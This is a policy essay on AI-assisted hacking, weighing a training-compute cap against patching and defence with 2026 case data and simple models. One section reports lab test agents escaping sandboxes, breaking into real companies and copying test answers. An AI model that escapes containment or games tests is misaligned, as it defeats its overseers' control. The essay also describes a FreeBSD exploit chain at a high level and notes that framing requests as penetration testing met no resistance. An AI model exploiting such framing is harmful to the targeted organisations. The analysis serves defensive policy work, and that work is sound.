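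CrowdStrike's evidence is easier to check than Anthropic's. The company published indicators of compromise, and The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) lists several traces that defenders can search for. CrowdStrike has its own commercial interest, since its advice to defenders includes installing a product like the one it sells. Still, its account is the closest there is to later corroboration of GTG-1002. In both campaigns, people chose the targets and stepped in at important moments while the model issued the commands. This similarity makes Anthropic's general description more believable, though it doesn't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

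The operation stood out for its speed and breadth. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person at a keyboard typically manages up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. In the attack on a Greek government body, for example, the operator supplied old leaked login keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, told iTnews that there was still no evidence of fully autonomous hacking.

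The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026. It found that Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies it examined, above all DeepSeek's cheaper "Flash" family. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), the FBI's explanation is that the Flash models are capable, cost little, and show no visible resistance when a user describes the request as penetration testing.

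Attackers seem to have chosen these models even though better ones existed. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, reported in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began to use AI. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5's researchers had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model from Moonshot AI, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. They also said they could not always tell which model an attacker had used.

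Only a low cap would therefore have affected Vapor Panda. If the Flash models took about as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, the lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, is the only one that would have forbidden them, and it would have had to take effect before DeepSeek trained them.

A cap on training compute also would not limit how long attackers run the models they already have. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, fourteen times the budget AISI allowed on The Last Ones. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would need about 10^20 FLOP to read that many, or one thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Aguirre proposes also counting the compute used to run a model, but a single attack would add very little to the total.

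The case for a cap is better when it rests on future attacks. ARTEX accepts any model, so every copy becomes a stronger attack tool whenever a developer publishes a stronger model. A year later, the same operator with the same scaffold and list of 200 organisations might get into many more of them. A cap set below the next generation of open-weight models would prevent that kind of upgrade. Even so, attacks could still become more capable for some time after a freeze, because attackers who now use Flash models could move up to Kimi K3 as it becomes cheaper to run.

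Better basic security could have changed the outcome in some of these cases. An attacker who used ARTEX alongside Claude Code agents stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) says the institutions lacked multifactor authentication, a second check after a password. This check might not have kept the attacker out, but requiring banks to use it would be a much smaller demand than binding every AI developer to a treaty.

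### How common the attacks are, and how much the models add

These cases don't show how often such attacks happen. In an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Publishing the most striking cases makes the danger look greater than the average case would. But a company knows only about the misuse it catches among its own customers, so there may be many attacks that nobody has traced to a model.

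Anthropic has published one broader sample, of 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of the accounts were used to write malicious software and other attack tools, by far the most common use. The sample helps show what attackers want from a model, but it covers only Claude users whom Anthropic detected, and writing an attack tool does not mean that the user broke into anything.

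Other counts are also hard to interpret. CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in part of October. Some of that rise may be real, and some may come from investigators having just learned to recognise ARTEX. The FBI mentions more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many belong to criminals. In one attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise, intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' systems. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

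It is even harder to say how much the models added. That would require comparing the same attackers on the same targets with a weaker model or none, and real attacks don't provide that comparison. The doubling TeamT5 reported compares the groups with their own past, but other things, such as their staffing or orders, may also have changed over that period. According to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*, CrowdStrike believed AI had mostly accelerated existing techniques in the attacks it saw in 2025.

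One small case allows a rough comparison between a model and a person, because each attacked separately within the same campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a lone operator in China followed by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. His DeepSeek agent searched for known flaws, ranked them and tried three by itself. All three attempts failed because the targets required a login or had switched off the setting that the attack relied on. The operator then attacked by hand through other flaws and in one case stole data, but he did not fully compromise any of his intended targets. In this campaign the agent did the research quickly but failed to break in, a result that covers only one model in May 2026.

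To support a particular ceiling, a report would have to show that an attack succeeded with a model above that ceiling and would have failed with a model below it. None of these reports comes close to showing that. They are good evidence that models make attacks faster and let one operator handle more targets, but both effects appear with models at the level of DeepSeek's cheaper ones. If states want to prevent those harms, a cap near the frontier is too high.

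### Break-ins by the laboratories' own agents

In the summer of 2026, some attacks came from AI laboratories' own test agents, which no one had told to attack a real organisation. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that OpenAI acknowledged one such case in July. While working on the ExploitGym test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model got out of a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

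Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. A model in a properly sealed environment could not have reached a real company, so three cases in 141,000 runs is weak evidence of how models behave when they have the chance.

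Meta confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had broken into an outside company after a similar testing mistake. Kimi K3, a model from another developer, got past the restrictions of an environment built on AISI's test software and copied answers from the internet. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Kimi K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites.

Many people took these incidents as proof of dangerous capability. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) wrote that the frontier "has crossed into autonomous cyber operations". A more sceptical reading is that the incidents were engineering failures. On this view, someone gave an attack program a live connection, it predictably attacked something, and the remedy is to disconnect it. In an open letter calling for such disconnection, nearly 500 scientists blamed both the models' behaviour and poor containment.

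Both readings can be true, because one is about what the models could do and the other is about why they had the opportunity. The containment failures explain how the agents reached outside companies, but the models still needed some skill to break in. AISI's tests can be criticized because nobody was responding to alarms, but it seems that real companies may not notice an intruder either. Two of the companies in Anthropic's cases learned of the break-in only when Anthropic told them.

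This is perhaps the best evidence for a cap in any of these cases. The developers have not published how much compute they used to train these models, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would very probably have prevented their training if it had come into force early enough. Preventing the break-ins would then not have depended on every laboratory and testing partner setting up its network correctly. However, properly disconnecting the tests from the internet would also have prevented the break-ins, without giving up anything else the models can do. That measure only addresses accidents, because it does not stop someone from deliberately connecting a capable model to the internet. The argument for a cap to prevent misuse therefore has to rest on the other cases.

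Even a cap meant to prevent accidents might have to be lower than one would guess. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although the stronger model may have done the difficult work there, and Sol later failed every run on AISI's Zero Energy range. Muse Spark broke into a real company despite completing none of the end-to-end attacks in CyScenarioBench. If negotiators used such tests to decide which models were too dangerous to train, they could easily set the cap above the training compute of a model that had already done what they wanted to prevent.

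## Would a cap reduce harm when defenders use the same models?

A cap would keep future models from both attackers and the people who patch software. It would reduce harm only if attackers had more to gain from a better model than defenders did. That depends largely on how long organisations take to install patches, which AI developers don't control.

### What large attacks cost

The $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024 is a poor guide to what a cap on hacking ability could save. Most of it was fraud, such as fake investment schemes, which a criminal can run without breaking into a computer system. The total also leaves out victims who never filed a complaint and the business that companies lose during a ransomware attack.

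Single large attacks give a better idea of the scale. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting package to release NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data. It reached companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Three months before the attack, Microsoft had published a patch for the main Windows flaw that NotPetya used. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, through a remote-access page that required only a password. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about $3 billion. Faster patching would have helped many of NotPetya's victims, but not Change Healthcare.

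If better models would raise the chance of another NotPetya from 5 to 15 per cent a year, a cap that prevented the rise would avoid an average of about $1 billion in damage a year, not counting deaths or smaller attacks. Nobody has measured the real change in risk, so this calculation only illustrates what a supporter of the cap would have to believe.

### The case for a cap

Attacks on this scale may have been rare because few groups had the skill and staff for them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, finds that its members' safety rules mostly guard against two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out a sophisticated attack, and completing a whole attack without human help. A gang with five skilled members has to choose its targets and may never spend a week on a small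 water company, but it may well spend $168, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy.

Some of the systems where a break-in could do the most harm are the slowest to be patched. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that critical infrastructure can run unpatched software for years or even decades. Some systems can't stop for an update, some depend on other old software, and some came from developers that have gone out of business. Chrome, which Google updates often, is much less exposed. A better model helps both Google and the people attacking Chrome, but a power company that can't install the patch gains little when a defender finds the flaw first.

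Publishing a patch can increase the danger for anyone who installs it late, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google's security teams found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack.

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint warning from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, supports much of this argument. In June the agencies' leaders wrote that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, and that late patching was especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles.

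The warning supports acting urgently more than it supports a cap. CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no secret sources for their conclusion. The agencies told organisations to use AI in their own defence, patch faster and tighten access controls, but did not propose any limit on training.

Public records don't show the large rise in exploited flaws that one might expect if attackers were already gaining as much as this case suggests. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that of roughly 95,000 flaws added to the public CVE register in 2026, only around 200 had reached the US government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks by mid-November. On the podcast *Open Source Security* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gave figures for the first half of the year that showed no year-on-year growth in exploited flaws. However, these figures count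 flaws rather than victims, and one flaw can let attackers into thousands of networks. They also miss break-ins with stolen passwords. In addition, developers were restricting their strongest models for part of the year.

### What defenders found with the same models

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, and a maintainer who finds a flaw can remove it for good. Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, is the largest public trial of this defensive use. In its first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws, but only 62 per cent as high or critical.

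Repair has been much slower than discovery. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of the reports will be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check. In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reporting.

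Garrity audited these figures and found that they don't reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he counted only 217 fixes and 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's itemised ledger. Garrity (2026) had found in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that severely. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. VulnCheck sells a rival source of information about flaws, but its criticisms rest on Anthropic's own records. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much danger Glasswing has averted. Even after discounting the totals heavily,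 though, the models have found far more real flaws than maintainers have repaired.

Organisations that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by an early Mythos Preview, compared with 22 fixes from Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw, while defenders had to find them all, and that making flaws easier to find removes much of that advantage. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and concluded that "the defects are finite".

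Epoch AI looked for a wider effect by counting high and critical flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was about 2.4 times its 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing's free usage also let these organisations search much more. A company will find 3.6 times as many flaws if it searches three times as much with a model that finds 20 per cent more per search, or if it searches the same amount with a model that finds 3.6 times as many per search. Only a comparison of old and new models on the same budget could separate the effect of better models from that of more searching. This matters because defenders could still spend more on searching under a cap.

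The file-transfer program curl, which runs in practically every phone and car, is a useful check because its maintainers had already used several AI tools, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year. Mythos Preview then reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says his team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug and three as false alarms. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities than the earlier tools. In November a newer Anthropic service reported 45 more vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five as real, all of low severity, and 36 as ordinary bugs.

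The curl case suggests that repeated searching and repair can leave very little for a stronger model to find, though Stenberg points out that one well-kept program can't show how good a model is on neglected code. The searching and repair took a great deal of work. By May the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them.

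### The race from discovery to installation

After someone finds a flaw, the maintainers have to confirm it, then write and publish a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch, usually after testing it. Attackers may discover the flaw independently at any point, or work it out from the published patch.

Installing a fix can take a long time even when writing it is quick. When details of the Java flaw Java4Shell leaked in November 2026, the maintainers published a fix the same day. But organisations had to replace Java everywhere they had installed it, including inside packaged applications, and Hackaday notes that the usual scanners for outdated components would not find it. Administrators also have good reasons to test fixes before installing them. A Microsoft update in April could send some Windows servers into a restart loop, according to Help Net Security's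 *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), and Microsoft had to issue a second update to correct it.

A made-up example shows why these delays matter so much. Suppose that without AI, attackers and maintainers would each need 1,000 days on average to find a certain flaw. Models cut this to 200 days for attackers and to 50 for maintainers, who know the code and got the best model first. Call the attackers' average a, the maintainers' average d, and the time from the maintainers' discovery to installation F. If each side is equally likely to find the flaw on any given day, then

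chance that the repair comes first = a / (a + d) × e^(−F/a)

The fraction is the chance that maintainers find the flaw before attackers do. The second term is the chance that attackers still haven't found it when the repair is in place.

Suppose the patch takes 14 days to write. A browser maker gets it onto users' machines in 3 more days, but a power company has to wait 365 days for its yearly shutdown.

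| | Chance attackers come first, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Browser (F = 17 days) | 51% | 27% |
| Power company (F = 379 days) | 66% | 88% |

The same models nearly halve the risk to the browser and raise the risk to the power company by a third. With these numbers, AI reduces the risk for defenders who can finish the repair within about 118 days and increases it for slower ones.

The browser gains only because maintainers' searches sped up more than attackers' did. If models had made both sides search ten times faster, defenders would have had to make and install repairs ten times faster to keep the same odds. The example also understates the power company's risk, because it leaves out attackers who study the published repair. If they can build an attack from it in a day, the company is exposed for almost the whole year unless it can disconnect the machine or switch off the faulty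 part.

Some software makers and governments are trying to shorten the delay. Oracle has moved its critical updates from a quarterly to a monthly schedule. In November the US government gave federal agencies three days to patch a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. Canonical lets paying customers of its Ubuntu operating system install AI-written repairs before its engineers have finished checking them. But administrators also have many more fixes to install. Microsoft had published more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, or nearly 500 a month, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday suggests that administrators start with fixes for the flaws attackers are already using, of which there were only 26 by October.

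### Does more investment eventually favour defence?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises a 2019 study by AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They found that in cyber security, extra investment tends to help attackers while overall investment is low. Their theory predicts that it helps defenders once overall investment is high enough.

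A simplified version of the argument needs only a little arithmetic. Imagine a program with 20 flaws. Each side has the same chance p of finding any one of them, and defenders immediately repair whatever they find. Attackers can use only the flaws they have found and defenders have missed, which on average number

20 × p × (1 − p)

If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers have about 1.8 flaws to use. At 50 per cent they have 5, but at 95 per cent only about 1, because defenders have repaired nearly all of them. The theory does not apply to every kind of weapon. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour attack.

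Curl seems to be past the peak, at least for serious flaws. Firefox may have been nearer to it, since a better model and more searching still found hundreds of flaws. But much other software doesn't meet the theory's conditions, above all that defenders repair what they find. If they repair only a share r of it, attackers have 20 × p × (1 − rp) flaws to use. With p at 95 per cent and r at 12 per cent, the share of Glasswing's open-source reports with a known patch, attackers have about 17 usable flaws, compared with about 1 if defenders repaired everything they found. As p rises, the number never starts to fall unless defenders repair more than half of what they find. Glasswing's share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, but most maintainers would have to act before better searching favoured defence.

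The theory also assumes a fixed program with a finite number of flaws, but programmers keep changing their code. Curl's maintainers merged over 300 changes in about three weeks this autumn. They have confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to May. Mozilla concedes that AI-written code could become too complex for humans to understand and add flaws as fast as models find them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cautions that the theory applies only to companies that invest in defence. The theory does not cover attackers who log in with a stolen password, as they did at Change Healthcare.

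Looking for one offence-defence balance across all software may therefore be a mistake. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to the cost of attacking, the damage done or the temptation to attack, and argues that shifting the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours. A cap could shift the balance towards defence for power stations but towards offence for browsers.

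### What a freeze would do

A freeze might give defenders time to repair known flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched flaws in Anthropic's open-source count rose by 532, or a little over three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports now waiting, even if no more arrived. This estimate is crude, since some reports are wrong and the pace should improve, but it suggests that a pause of a few months would achieve little. New reports would also keep coming, because people would still be using existing models to find flaws. A freeze would, however, keep attackers from getting a much better model in the meantime, which would most help operators who can't speed up their repairs.

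A freeze could also leave defenders worse off. Attackers would keep the open-weight models they have and could run them for longer, while defenders would lose the next improvement in sorting real flaws from false alarms and in writing repairs, both of which now take up maintainers' time. Stenberg found that a few of the patches suggested by Anthropic's service were nearly right, but most of the fixes still needed human work. Defenders would also lose the kind of head start that Glasswing gave them by providing a better model than attackers had, because attackers' models could catch up with the best ones permitted under a cap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* makes a similar point about fields that approach a performance ceiling. When nobody can get a better model, safety depends on whether the ability favours attack or defence.

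Defenders could probably manage for a while without better tools for finding flaws, since they already know of more flaws than they can repair. Going without better repair tools would hurt them more, and a limit on training compute can't block one kind of tool and allow the other. However, the models defenders already have can do some of the repair work. Anthropic reports that companies used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

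A freeze therefore seems more likely to reduce harm if governments and companies use the time to replace unsupported equipment and pay for repairs. They could do both without a cap, and there is little sign that they would do more with one. In May, Stenberg asked the companies that depend on curl, which is installed on billions of devices, to fund more developers, but he did not expect anything significant to change.

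## Can hacking skill be held back while coding skill advances?

If developers could build a model that repairs software well but attacks it badly, governments could require such models instead of capping compute, and maintainers would keep getting better repair tools. If nobody can build one, a cap on hacking skill is close to a cap on coding skill, and probably on general ability too. The evidence from 2026 suggests that skill at finding flaws rises almost automatically with coding skill, while skill at building exploits can lag well behind it.

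### One flaw, repaired and exploited

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory error that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. The error had been in FreeBSD's network file-sharing code for 17 years. When another computer tries to identify itself, FreeBSD copies part of its message into a 128-byte block of memory, starting 32 bytes in, which leaves room for 96 bytes. FreeBSD checks the length of the incoming data against a limit of 400 bytes, so a stranger can write up to 304 bytes past the end of the block.

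A model looking for a buffer overflow does the same things as a programmer looking for an ordinary bug. It has to read code it has never seen, notice that outside data reaches a block of memory, and work out what happens when the data is longer than the programmer expected. It can then send an overlong message to a test machine and see whether the machine crashes. If it doesn't, the model has to revise its guess and try again, perhaps for hours.

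The repair from here is short. A maintainer can make the check match the space actually available, resend the overlong message to confirm that FreeBSD now rejects it, and make sure normal connections still work.

The exploit takes much longer. As in the hospital example, the surplus bytes can make the machine run the attacker's instructions, but only if nothing blocks them. Mythos Preview had to establish that the usual protections did not apply. The compiler had left out its usual guard value because the programmer had declared the block as whole numbers instead of text, and FreeBSD loads its core at a predictable address. The server also ignores messages without a valid identifier, so the model found another request that reveals most of what an attacker needs to construct one. The attack needed over 1,000 bytes but each message had room for only 200, so the model split it across six. The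 finished exploit lets anyone who can reach the server take full control of it. Nobody helped the model after the initial request. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

Finding a flaw to fix it and finding one to attack it are the same work until the program crashes. After that, an attacker needs specialised knowledge of security protections and must get every step in a long sequence to work. This later work can also help defenders. Carlini and colleagues say that from the code alone they might have assumed a guard value made one flaw harmless, and that only trying to exploit it showed how urgent the repair was.

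The number of steps in an attack also affects how large an improvement appears. Suppose, for illustration, that a repair takes two difficult steps and an exploit takes ten, and that a new model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent for its predecessor. The chance of completing the repair more than doubles, from 0.6^2 = 36 per cent to 0.9^2 = 81 per cent, while the chance of completing the exploit rises almost 60-fold, from 0.6^10 = 0.6 per cent to 0.9^10 = 35 per cent.

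### How Mythos Preview learned to write exploits

Mythos Preview made a jump of about that size. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. In a test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

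Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. It says the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

A rival hypothesis, proposed outside the company in April 2026, is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on hacking tasks. Hacking suits that method unusually well. A program can check automatically whether an attack succeeded, there is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and Anthropic already had sealed test environments that it could have turned into exercises. Supporters can also point out that a model's sudden improvement in one skill often comes from targeted training, and that Mythos Preview's gains were very large in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other subjects.

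This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has backed it with information from inside the company. The argument from the pattern of gains is also weakened because success rates compound over the many steps of a long attack, so a general rise in reliability could produce the same spike in exploits.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview does not settle whether the model's hacking skill came from targeted training or from general improvement. It describes training on a mix of public, private and synthetic data, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", which is compatible with either account. The word "explicitly" is also compatible with both, because a developer could reward a model for reproducing and repairing security bugs, regard that as programming practice, and still teach it much of what an attacker needs. The card does offer some support for Anthropic's account,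 since it reports general gains above the company's previous trend. The case for targeted training would be stronger if only the cyber scores had jumped, as they did on Epoch AI's index.

Whether a compute cap is the right rule depends on which account is correct. If hacking skill follows from general skill, a developer can't avoid it by leaving out security exercises, and a cap on training compute would limit hacking and programming by similar amounts. If hacking skill comes mostly from targeted training, a developer could add it without training a bigger model, so the cap would leave much of the danger in place. States would then do better to restrict the security exercises, though this would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips but would have to search a company's private training data for hacking tasks.

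A fairly simple experiment could decide between these accounts. A developer would continue training two copies of a partly trained model with equal compute, one on ordinary programming tasks and the other with hacking tasks mixed in. If both copies ended up nearly equally good at exploits, Anthropic's account would be right for that model. Anthropic could also publish exploit scores from before and after post-training, or list the kinds of exercise it used.

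### Do cyber scores follow coding scores?

Newer models tend to be better at both programming and hacking, so their scores on the two would correlate even if neither skill had anything to do with the other. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate in the same way, because both increase with age. To find out whether coding and hacking skill are really connected, one has to remove the part of the correlation that release dates explain. Write r for the correlation between coding and cyber scores, and c and s for the correlations of coding and cyber scores with release date. The correlation that remains is

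(r − c × s) / √((1 − c²) × (1 − s²))

If coding scores and cyber scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date, release dates alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between them, so a reported correlation of 0.81 would be no evidence of any further connection. Even a reported correlation of 0.9 would fall to 0.47 after controlling for release date. A chart in which both sets of scores rise together is therefore weak evidence that the two skills are linked. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative.

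The best such comparison is between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says the company did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks. Opus 5 still did better on them than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains. If one accepts Anthropic's description of the training, this supports the claim that models that get better at coding also get better at hacking without being trained for it.

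On many general tests, Opus 5 was comparable to or better than Mythos 5, released about six weeks earlier, but it fell short on cyber tests. *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi's summary of the results, reports that the model identified flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but exploited far fewer. In the Firefox test, it had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but its complete successes were only about halfway between Opus 4.8's level and Mythos 5's. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it was close to Mythos 5 when each attempt had two hours but fell behind when each had six.

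The newer model was therefore the weaker attacker, so release dates can't explain why two models of similar general ability differed so widely at exploits. Opus 5 may have lacked training that Mythos 5 had, or it may have been a little less reliable over the long sequences that exploits require. The results at two and six hours fit the second explanation quite well but don't rule out the first. Either way, skill at exploiting flaws lagged behind general ability, while skill at finding them kept pace. Mythos 5.1 later widened the gap, and Anthropic reports that it substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

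The open-weight model Kimi K3, which came out in July, departs from the trend even more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports scores competitive with those of the best American models on several programming tests, including the software engineering tests DeepSWE and FrontierSWE. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested the model on attacks. The table also includes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking before Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

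| Model | DeepSWE | FrontierSWE | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.5 | 81.2 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2 | 67.3 | 24 |

Moonshot reported the programming scores itself, and OpenAI reported Sol's 78.5, so the set-ups may differ. The gap in the last column is too large for such differences to matter much. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20 successes. Zero in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 per cent, still far below the best models' 49 per cent. But all 41 tasks concern one component of one browser, so Kimi K3 may be less weak at exploiting other software.

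Kimi K3 did better at intrusion. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it kept track of an attack, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. Any programming agent needs those general skills. In some runs it did useful vulnerability research but never turned it into a confirmed break-in, which again suggests that a model that programs well is most likely to fall short on exploits.

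One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude Fable 5, the strongest model Anthropic then offered to the general public. Fable has safeguards that block much offensive work, so training on its answers would provide plenty of examples of good programming and few exploits. The accusation is unproven. If it is true, Kimi K3 shows that a developer can give a model programming skill without most of the exploit skill, but only by relying on someone else's stronger model.

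These comparisons involve a handful of models, and companies chose many of the tests themselves. They show that coding and exploit scores don't always move together, but not that a gap between them lasts. Opus 4.6 was good at finding and repairing flaws but had almost no success at exploiting them, and Anthropic's next big model closed most of that gap within two months.

### Leaving hacking out of the training data

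Several developers have deliberately tried to limit their models' hacking skill while preserving coding skill. Moonshot made the most informative attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises, while trying to preserve general coding skill. The model scored 81.0 per cent on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without these removals.

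A drop of 9.5 points doubles the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The test may also be too easy to show the full effect, since the untreated model scores over 90 per cent. The treated model might do much worse on harder tasks, where an attack needs many steps to succeed. The test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so it's unclear from the score which ability suffered. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

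This is also the closest we have to an experiment that would settle the argument over Mythos Preview, and it gives some support to both sides. Cyber training clearly helped, but a model without most of it still solved four-fifths of the tasks, presumably by using its programming knowledge and whatever slipped past the filter. K3.1 Pro also did better than its predecessor despite the filtering. In this case, the filter removed less hacking skill than one round of general progress had added, so it slowed the increase without stopping it.

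It is unclear whether the filter reduced the model's programming ability. Moonshot says it retained general coding skills, but The Indian Express gives no side-by-side coding scores for the two versions. Some loss would be unsurprising, because the same training text can teach both coding and hacking. A bug report that explains how an overlong message crashes FreeBSD helps a model learn to fix the flaw and to begin to exploit it.

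Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, an open model it released on 4 November. According to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited the cyber material to "defensive" content and filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and penetration testing. Defenders also use reverse engineering and penetration testing, so the filter probably removes some useful knowledge too. The article doesn't report scores with and without the filter, so Hy4 shows what Tencent intended but provides little evidence of whether the method works.

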